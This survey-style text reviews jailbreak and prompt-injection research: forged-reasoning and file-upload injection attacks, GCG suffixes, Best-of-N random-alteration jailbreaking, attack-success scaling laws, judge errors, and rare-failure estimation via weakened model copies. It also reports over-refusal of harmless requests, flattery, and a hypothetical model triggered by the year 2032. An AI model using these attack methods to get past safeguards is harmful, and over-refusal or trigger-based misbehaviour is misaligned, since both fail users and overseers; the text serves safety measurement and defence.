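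Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models and found that their reasoning seldom changed whether they refused. A simple classifier that read the activations at the first reasoning token could predict whether the model would refuse. Given one eventual refusal and one eventual compliance, it ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. After the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same outcome. Some of the reasoning looked like deliberation, swinging between refusal and compliance, but 71% to 92% of these swings had no significant effect on the answer.

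Being able to predict a model's answer early doesn't prove that the model decided early, because many requests are easy to classify. The results are also compatible with Yang and colleagues' table, since replacing a model's reasoning can change its answer even if the model rarely switches answers when its reasoning is left alone.

Other reasoning models fail later in their reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes poorly aligned models whose activations signal refusal until the last tokens before the answer, where the signal drops sharply. Longer reasoning can also make alignment failures more common. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026), the failure rate on Qwen3-8B rose from 7.3% without reasoning to 16.6% with 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

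### Text that sounds like someone else

The explanations above don't cover agents that obey commands hidden in web pages, because those commands may contain nothing harmful to refuse. Developers use tags to mark whether each piece of text comes from the system prompt, the user, a tool, or the model's own reasoning or replies. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer the source mostly from how the text sounds, and that the tags have little influence.

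To measure this, they took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped each passage in all five kinds of tag in turn and trained a classifier to tell from the model's activations which tag was present. Because the wording was identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening. Text written in the style of the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning when it had the correct tags, 83% when it had none and 85% when tags marked it as the user's. On four open models, real users' messages scored 76% to 88% as user text even when tags marked them as tool output.

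One attack added forged reasoning to harmful requests. Without the forgery, six OpenAI models from 2025 each complied with at most 4% of the requests. With it, three complied with more than 80%, and the other three, all GPT-5 models, complied with 17% to 52%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. When another model rewrote the forgeries in a way that kept the argument but changed the style, the attack's average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

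To test ordinary prompt injection, Ye and colleagues placed a command to upload a secret file on web pages, using 212 different framings. Over 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group where it registered least strongly as user text inside the model, and 70% of the time in the group where it registered most strongly. Simply stating that the text came from the user often made it register more strongly. The framings may differ in other ways that affect obedience, and the internal measurements cover only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. Still, the rewriting experiment gives good reason to think that style matters.

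The finding also makes it less likely that keeping the user's text separate from their own exempts these models from the theorem about long prompts.

### Whether more of the same data would help

The accounts overlap heavily, and for a GCG suffix they largely describe one failure at different levels. The suffix is chosen to make the model begin its reply agreeably, consists of gibberish that safety training rarely covers, and draws the model's attention away from the words that trigger refusal.

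These explanations differ in which other attacks they account for. Competing objectives can make a model fail even when the wording is familiar. Mismatched generalisation predicts failures on forms of input that safety training didn't cover, and new failures whenever a model learns to read another form. If safety training is shallow, anything that changes the opening of the response should work, including sampling repeatedly until an unusual first word appears. Attention capture mainly explains optimised suffixes. Only role confusion explains why models follow harmless-looking commands from the wrong source.

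Adding more ordinary refusals would do little to close most of these gaps. Mismatched generalisation is a partial exception, because training on examples of a new format can protect against that format, but the developer has to think of it first. The kind of data and the way it is used seem to matter more. Qi and colleagues needed only 256 unusual examples to stop most prefilling attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens nearly three times as strongly as standard preference training did. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* achieved similar safety gains with 1.7% of the usual data by choosing the examples with the steepest late drop in the refusal signal.

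Even with better-chosen data, a model can learn to reject legitimate requests. Ri and colleagues tested six training methods meant to make reasoning models safer. One reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 87% to 31%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 6% to 45%. Ye and colleagues expect a similar problem with training against prompt injection, because a model that learns to distrust every request to upload a file will also distrust those from its own user.

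## Repeated attempts and the measurement of attack success

An attacker who meets a refusal can simply ask again. If every attempt on a request has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99.99% after 1,000. This calculation doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each refusal and writes a better prompt.

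### Why the average risk is not enough

The formula applies to one request, while an attack success rate covers a list of requests, and attempts are much more likely to succeed on some than on others. Suppose every request on one list has a 1% chance of success per attempt. On another list, half the requests have a 1.99% chance and half have a 0.01% chance, so the average is also 1%. A request counts as broken once an attempt on it succeeds.

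| Attempts per request | Broken if every request has a 1% chance | Broken if half have 1.99% and half have 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 82% |

By 1,000 attempts, the easy half of the second list has been broken, and further progress depends on requests that break once in 10,000 tries. For a given average, the success rate after repeated attempts is always lower when the risks are unequal than when they are equal. A tester who knows only the single-attempt average therefore can't work out how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

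Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much the spread of success rates across requests matters. They put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling settings and drew 49 responses to each request under each setting. Under almost every setting, about 20% of individual responses succeeded, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which was often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

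### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested how often an attacker could succeed through repeated attempts alone. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and altered each one at random by scrambling letters, switching capitals and changing characters. The target model answered the altered request once, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer was harmful. If it wasn't, the program tried again with a new random alteration, up to 10,000 times. The researchers then checked every response flagged as harmful by hand.

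With the full 10,000 attempts, the method succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models at the time. Asking once without alterations had worked on 0.6% of the requests with Claude and none with Gemini. With GPT-4o, 100 attempts per request were enough to succeed on half of them, at a total cost of about $9.

When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. Altering the requests still helped. On the strongest text models from three developers, 500 altered attempts got harmful answers to between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as 500 repeats of the plain request. Vega and colleagues mostly found no such advantage, but they used 25 tries on smaller open models.

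As the number of attempts N grew, the attack success rate (ASR) on most models followed a curve close to

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law. When the success rate is high, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to the share of requests still unbroken, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides that share by about the same factor. If b is 0.3, the factor is 2, and cutting the unbroken share from 50% to 5% takes roughly 2,000 times as many attempts. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 text attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to break.

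### Where the power law comes from

A power law is odd here, because for any single request (1 − p)ⁿ shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the explanation in how risk is spread across requests. Let f(p) be the density of single-attempt success chances over the list. The share of requests still unbroken after n attempts is

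U(n) = ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

When n is large, only requests with a tiny p are left, and for those (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np). Now suppose that near zero the density behaves like C × p^(b−1), for some constants C and b. Substituting u = np gives

U(n) ≈ C ∫ e^(−np) p^(b−1) dp = C × n^(−b) ∫ e^(−u) u^(b−1) du = C × Γ(b) × n^(−b)

The last integral, the gamma function Γ(b), doesn't depend on n, so the unbroken share falls as n^(−b). The requests still unbroken after n attempts are roughly those with p below 1/n, and with this density their share is proportional to (1/n)^b. The chance that any given request remains unbroken falls exponentially with n, but there are always some harder requests left.

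Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: if the total follows a power law, the density must have this shape near zero. Their account explains an exception in Hughes and colleagues' data. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate rose faster than any power law because attacks succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so no large group of nearly unbreakable requests slowed the rise.

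The same idea makes testing cheaper. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made n attempts on each of 159 requests, fitted a standard family of curves, the Beta distribution, to the spread of risks, and extrapolated to a larger budget N:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

Here α comes from the fitted distribution and takes the place of b. The method's predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points across 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. The obvious alternative, putting each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, was off by 12.04 points. If a request has no successes in 100 attempts, this alternative sets p to zero and so predicts that the request will never succeed, however large N becomes.

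Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. When the target was GPT-4.1-mini, adversarial suffixes written by a model trained for the task initially succeeded more often than random alterations. The random alterations had overtaken them by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the suffixes.

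### Whether the power law lasts

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack changes the form of the curve. They write the unbroken share as

U(n) ≈ C × n^(−ν) × e^(−μn)

μ is zero if some requests are almost perfectly safe, which leaves a power law with exponent ν. It is positive if even the safest request has some minimum chance of failing, and the exponential factor then eventually dominates. In the experiments, plain repeated sampling gave a power law, while adding optimised adversarial text to the requests introduced the exponential factor on small open models such as Llama 3.2 3B. On GPT-Turbo-4.5, a stronger model, the curve stayed close to a power law even under attack.

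Biroli disputes both parts of this account. In an attack with up to 10,000 noisy variants of each of 400 requests, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Biroli attributes the rise to a distribution of risks whose density shrinks faster than any power of p as p approaches zero.

Biroli attributes the exponential stretch to the list's finite length. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once all the others have broken, the unbroken share is the chance that this request survives n attempts, (1 − p)ⁿ, divided by the number of requests. That share falls exponentially with n for any model. Biroli tested this explanation on random subsets of the 400 requests and found that the curves for smaller subsets became exponential earlier. A curve he fitted to the first 100 attempts predicted the unbroken share at larger budgets to within a factor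 of about 1.2 on two Qwen models, whereas Feng and colleagues' method was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

The subsets are good evidence that a benchmark alone can produce a crossover. They don't refute Halder and colleagues, who saw the crossover with optimised attacks, because Biroli used random noise and says his model doesn't describe attacks that search step by step. Repeating the subset test with optimised suffixes would help settle whether the benchmark explains their crossover too. When any such curve is measured on a few hundred requests, its far end depends on a handful of very hard ones, so extrapolating much beyond it would be unwise.

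### Attempts that can't be compared

These measurements assume that repeated attempts can produce different responses. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one of their own experiments in *Depth, Not Breadth* violated this assumption. They had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model running at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so the 100 responses amounted to a single attempt. They reran everything at temperature 1 and now recommend counting the distinct responses to each request as a routine check.

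Their corrected data also show why the share of attempts that a defence stops is a poor guide to its strength. Across 100 requests with 100 attempts each, one defence stopped 99.8% of attempts and another stopped 95.6%, yet the first was breached on more requests. The roughly 20 successful attempts against it were spread over 12 requests, while the roughly 440 against the second were concentrated on 10.

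Published comparisons of attacks often allow them different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one by Huang and colleagues (2023), who reported that changing a model's sampling settings succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on only 31%. The first method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while GCG had one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries too, for instance by using the suffixes it produced during its search.

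Much of the apparent power of elaborate jailbreaks may come from extra tries. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another benchmark and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at temperature 2. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, though with a different judge.

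Part of that 83% is due to the requests themselves, some of which ask for nothing harmful, such as how adult websites' subscriptions work. Of the ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one clearly did.

The number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on the open model Vicuna using 50 requests. One repeatedly rewrites the request, and the other wraps it in a science-fiction story. When rewriting had five parallel searches of up to five rounds and the story had a single try, rewriting succeeded 64% of the time and the story 32%. When each could produce at most five responses, the story succeeded 66% of the time and rewriting 16%. The number of responses may not explain the whole reversal, because the change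 also left rewriting with a single starting point. Nguyen and colleagues also ran each version only once.

### What the judge counts as success

Many early jailbreak papers counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, even if it was useless. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They also paid people to rate 1,361 responses, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 (not jailbroken) to 1 (fully jailbroken). Searching for refusal phrases gave scores 0.48 higher than the human ratings on average, and tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order.

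Their own judge, a language model with written instructions, scores a response as

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A response that avoids refusing but contains nothing useful scores zero. This judge's average error was only 0.01.

The two methods give such different results partly because jailbreaks make models less capable as well as more likely to comply. Souly and colleagues tested this on Dolphin, a model that answers harmful requests without a jailbreak because its makers removed its safety training. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions.

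Nguyen and colleagues found the same problem two years later. They tested eight attacks on three open models and scored the results in three ways. Translating requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Guarani, had a success rate of 96% when scored by a search for refusal phrases, 63% by a trained classifier, and 2.7% by a language model following Souly and colleagues' instructions. It ranked first among the eight attacks under the first two methods and last under the third. The researchers read 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 were just the request translated back into English.

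A judge can distort a comparison even when it is equally accurate on both models. Let α be the true share of harmful responses, TPR the share of those that the judge catches, and FPR the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate for single attempts as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two models each give harmful responses half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. If the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, the measured success rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of the second model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones, the measured rate is 60%. The second model therefore looks considerably worse even though the two are equally safe.

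Repeated attempts magnify these mistakes, because each attempt is another chance for the judge to flag a safe response by accident. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently each time, then after 100 attempts per request it will report about 63% of requests as broken, even on a model that never fails. This figure comes from the repeated-attempt formula, with the judge's error rate in place of p.

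Nguyen and colleagues' results on Llama 2 7B fit that pattern. They sampled 100 responses to each of 50 unaltered requests, far fewer than the 10,000 that other testers have drawn. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% when judged by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the language model. When they read the responses informally themselves, they found a share of about 42%. Repetition therefore exposed real failures, but fewer than half as many as the crude refusal-phrase method indicated.

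Hughes and colleagues checked responses by hand, which guards against false alarms of this kind. However, their program sometimes stopped on a false alarm, and the request then counted as unbroken even though further attempts might have broken it. This made the success rate appear to level off on some models. Biroli used automatic judges for scoring and audited a sample of responses from one Qwen model. The auditor considered only 14% of the responses flagged by his main judge to be harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the judge released with HarmBench. His curves had much the same shape under both judges, but their level does not measure how often responses were actually harmful.

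People differ on what counts as harm, so some disagreement would remain even if judges made no mistakes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, 23 gave none, and most of the others took one from earlier work or left the definition to the judge.

They then applied eight common judges to the same 1,040 responses, which came from a GCG attack on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. A human annotator found that the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3, which is no real difference. The HarmBench classifier put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, making Llama 2 look weaker. OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, making Llama 3 look weaker. The classifier missed fake news and fake reviews, while the moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.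 Only the moderation tool's gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the responses, but they split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 real successes.

Even the human labels depended on how harm was defined. Wan and colleagues counted instructions for weapons or hacking as harmful whether or not they would work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly deceive someone. An absurd story about pirates therefore didn't count, even though it complied with the request. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. With one judge that scored responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

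### What a success rate has to state

A result that can be compared with others might read, "With up to 100 independent attempts per request at temperature 1, at least one response gave specific, usable help on 38 of 159 listed requests." The reader also needs the judge's version, instructions and cutoff for success, and its error rates on each model and attack in the comparison. If the judge also guided the attack, the attack may only have raised that judge's scores, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend a separate judge for the final score.

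The unaltered requests should get the same number of attempts, at the same settings, as the attack. Otherwise nobody can tell how much the attack added beyond repetition alone. Since the ranking of attacks can change as the number of attempts grows, a curve showing success rates at several attempt budgets is much more informative than a single percentage.

Researchers can rarely fill in a missing detail later unless they recorded every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the available logs from earlier work were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

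## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A prompt that makes a model fail proves that the failure is possible, but not how often it will happen, because whoever found the prompt was trying to cause a failure and most users are not. Jones and colleagues warn that an optimised search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by searching the wrong kind of prompt.

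A test with no failures is weak evidence that a model won't fail in deployment. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 prompts at random from the expected traffic and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is still about 5% when p is 0.3%. At a billion prompts a day, that rate would mean three million failures a day. In general, n prompts without a failure rule out only rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate of one in a billion takes about three billion prompts.

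Measuring a small failure rate takes even more samples than ruling out a large one. With n samples and a failure rate of p, the typical relative error is about 1/√(np). Measuring a rate of one in 10,000 to within 10% therefore takes about a million responses.

### Harmful answers to unchanged requests

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests from Souly and colleagues' benchmark, without any jailbreak. Each model answered every request once, always choosing the most probable token, and then 10,000 times at temperature 1. A small judge model scored every response from 0 to 1, and responses scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

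| Model | Requests answered harmfully in one response | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo, the number of requests rose from one to 56. The models' ranking also depended on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but more after about 1,000 responses per request.

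Some of the increase may come from the change in temperature, and some from the judge's false alarms, which add up over 10,000 responses. The judge can't have raised many false alarms on Olmo's responses, because it flagged none of them for 82% of the requests. But Llama's responses may have been harder to judge, so the 74% is best treated as an upper estimate.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

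Sampling 10,000 responses to each of 313 requests produces over three million responses per model, yet still provides little information about failures rarer than one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues therefore tested importance sampling, which requires fewer responses and which statisticians have long used for rare events. The tester modifies a copy of the model so that it fails often, samples from the copy, and corrects the estimate for the difference between the two models.

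Fix one request. Let p(y) be the probability that the target model gives response y, let q(y) be the same probability for the copy, and let h(y) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not. The probability of a harmful response is

P = Σ p(y) × h(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y)

Multiplying and dividing by q(y) changes nothing, but it turns the sum into an average over the copy's responses. The tester can estimate that average by drawing k responses from the copy:

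P ≈ (1/k) × Σ w(yᵢ) × h(yᵢ), where w(y) = p(y) / q(y)

The weight w corrects for the copy giving harmful responses more often than the target does. If the copy is 2,000 times as likely as the target to give a certain harmful response, that response gets a weight of 1/2,000. The estimate is right on average as long as the copy can produce every harmful response that the target can.

Suppose the copy gives 1,000 responses, and the 200 harmful ones have an average weight of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Their weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated failure rate of 10⁻⁴ for the target. Multiplying the harmful share by the average weight, 20% × 5 × 10⁻⁴, gives the same result. At that rate, a tester sampling from the target would need 10,000 responses, on average, to see one failure.

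The best possible copy would give only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the target does. Then q(y) = p(y) × h(y) / P, every weight equals P, and a single response gives P exactly. Nobody can build this copy without already knowing P, so in practice testers try to get as close to it as they can.

Angell and colleagues made their copies by partly removing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found. Two further settings kept each copy close to its target. One blended the two models' probabilities for each token. With the other, the copy wrote only the opening of the response and the target wrote the rest. Both models assign the same probabilities after that switch, so later tokens don't change the weight. This works well for refusals because the first few tokens largely determine whether a model refuses. The researchers chose the settings using a tenth of the requests,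 then applied them to every request.

For most requests, 1,000 responses from the copy gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the target. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in reply to harmless questions, and it reduced the number of samples most for the rarer of the two.

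The comparison can't show how well the method does on much rarer failures. If 10,000 ordinary responses to a request contain ten failures, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The researchers also had to leave out requests on which ordinary sampling found no failures. One of their estimates for Phi-4 was a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to check with any feasible amount of ordinary sampling.

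### When the weights become unreliable

Weakening the copy's refusals further produces more harmful responses, but it can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose a target has a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing, split equally between two kinds of harmful response. The copy gives the first kind 20% of the time, with a weight of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the second kind once in 100,000 responses, with a weight of 5. A tester who draws 1,000 responses will miss the second kind 99% of the time and report about half the true risk. The other 1% of the time, one response with a weight of 5 raises the estimate to about 50 times the true risk. Averaging the estimates over many repetitions would give the true risk, but a single estimate is almost always wrong.

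Worse, the 99% of runs that miss the second kind look reliable, because all their weights are similar. Testers often check the spread of the weights for problems, but this check can't detect responses that the copy never gave.

Long responses make this harder because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the copy gave every token in a 200-token response a probability 5% too low, the weight would be off by a factor of about 28,500. Letting the target take over early in the response avoids much of this error, but only for failures that depend on how the response begins. It may not help with an agent that deletes a database in its fortieth step, because the agent's first steps may have been normal.

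Single estimates can scatter widely even for moderately rare events. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compares estimation methods on an event with a probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁵. Estimates from an established method that steers generation towards promising partial responses averaged 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, with a scatter of 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, and 7.5% of its runs returned zero.

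Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went further by training the copy's weights. Angell and colleagues' method needs some harmful responses to choose its settings, which is a problem when nobody can find any. Yang and colleagues instead train on a quantity that rises smoothly as the model gets closer to failing. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original and grows when the weights become unstable.

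They tested this method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹. For the best-verified events between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, it was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. After training on GPT-2, and with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. The events were things like particular tokens appearing, and the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters. It is much harder to write a smooth function that can stand in for an event like "gives usable help with a weapon".

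### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Even a perfect estimate for one request would be a poor guide to others. Angell and colleagues asked another model for 25 plain rewordings of each request, none meant as an attack. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. Ordinary sampling, with 100 responses per request, showed the same general pattern. Llama-3.1-8B answered 11% of the original requests harmfully, and 61% when the researchers used each request's worst rewording.

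A developer therefore needs to know how bad the worst prompts in the coming traffic will be. Jones and colleagues forecast this from a small test, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and look at S(ψ), the share of prompts that score above ψ. For many distributions the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line in the extreme tail:

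log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The riskiest of n prompts should sit roughly where S(ψ) = 1/n. Solving for its probability pₙ gives a power law:

−log pₙ ≈ C × n^(−k), where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest one in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest one in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halved when the number of prompts grew tenfold. If that pattern continues, the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest of 100,000. A tester who tried each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failure.

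Jones and colleagues assume that the line is straight. The theory allows three shapes for the tail, and they chose the one called Gumbel partly by analogy with how a model's training error falls as training grows.

To test the forecasts, researchers had a model write up to 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each prompt, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence as the response, which takes a single pass and no sampling. They then used the results from 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

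The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when going from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But a single forecast can be badly wrong. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% accuracy figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

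The specific sentence is also only one of many ways a model could give the same dangerous information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt and searched them for a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, which is more encouraging, although those probabilities were much larger and therefore easier to forecast.

The same fitted tail gives the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one response:

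1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This is the repeated-attempt formula with a different risk for each attempt. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk can be high even when each prompt is unlikely to cause a failure. A developer who removes only the riskiest prompts may leave most of the risk in place.

These forecasts could use Angell and colleagues' estimates in place of the specific sentence. They tried a related calculation on 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% of them to predict the highest risk among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of tested requests with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a risk above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but entirely new requests would be a harder test, because the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both groups.

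Both calculations assume that future prompts come from the same population as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues also tested their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones spans six orders of magnitude. They argue that the line should continue that far. It may, but ten points at the end of a small sample are weak evidence for that.

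### Rare outputs over random prompts

Some failures come almost entirely from rare prompts. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. No amount of testing on today's prompts would reveal the failure, but it would become common in 2032. Hilton argues that looking inside the model is more promising here than sampling its outputs.

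Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, reduced the problem to its simplest form. A program draws a random prompt x from a stated distribution D, and the model M always picks its most probable next token. The task is to estimate

P(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D

for a target token t that hardly ever comes out on top. They used eight distributions and tiny models of one to four layers. By running about 4.3 billion random prompts through each model, they established which tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The estimation methods then got a budget equal to only about 65,000 prompts. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, random sampling on that budget has less than one chance in 10,000 of seeing the token even once.

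One group of methods applies importance sampling to prompts, using gradients to search for ones that produce the target token. Another splits each activation just before the output into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then pairs every such part with every remainder. This turns 65,000 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the pairing is only valid if the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton found that both beat random sampling and that importance sampling performed best.

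*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows that this ranking depended on the scoring. Wu and Hilton's main score becomes infinite when a method returns zero, so they had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them, which a developer can't do when the risk is unknown. Without the adjustment, for the rarest tokens, the prompt searches often found no prompt that produced the token, so they returned zero. A zero is the most dangerous error because it looks like proof of safety. The pairing method avoided zeros, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

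Parulekar and Liu added their own method, which moves activations towards the target token in stages. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the pairing method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the pairing method did best because its errors were overestimates. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates the chance of failure.

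These methods are not close to practical use on large models. The random prompts consist of independent tokens, unlike any real message, and some activations that the staged method reaches may not correspond to any possible text. The "true" probabilities are also imprecise at the low end of the range. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion prompts yield about four hits, so the relative error is around 48%.

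### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied the staged approach to commercial models, with access only to prompts and responses. Their method, RARETRAP, writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. If each event in a series F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ is a stricter version of the one before, then

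P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

They tested for extremely long responses, which waste computing time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the goal was a response of at least 6,000 tokens. The program sent 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the responses had at least 492 tokens. It kept the 100 prompts responsible and made small random changes to them, rejecting any change that took the response below 492. This gave a new set of 1,000 prompts, all above that length. The longest tenth of these responses reached 1,022 tokens, and after another round the threshold was 2,243. In the final set, about 23% reached 6,000. The estimate is therefore

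0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 2.33 × 10⁻⁴

It took 3,700 queries. The same number of random prompts would have produced, on average, less than one response of that length.

In four settings where Eshra and colleagues could compare the method with ordinary sampling, the method's average over five runs fell within the range that sampling allowed. They make no claim about its accuracy for much smaller probabilities.

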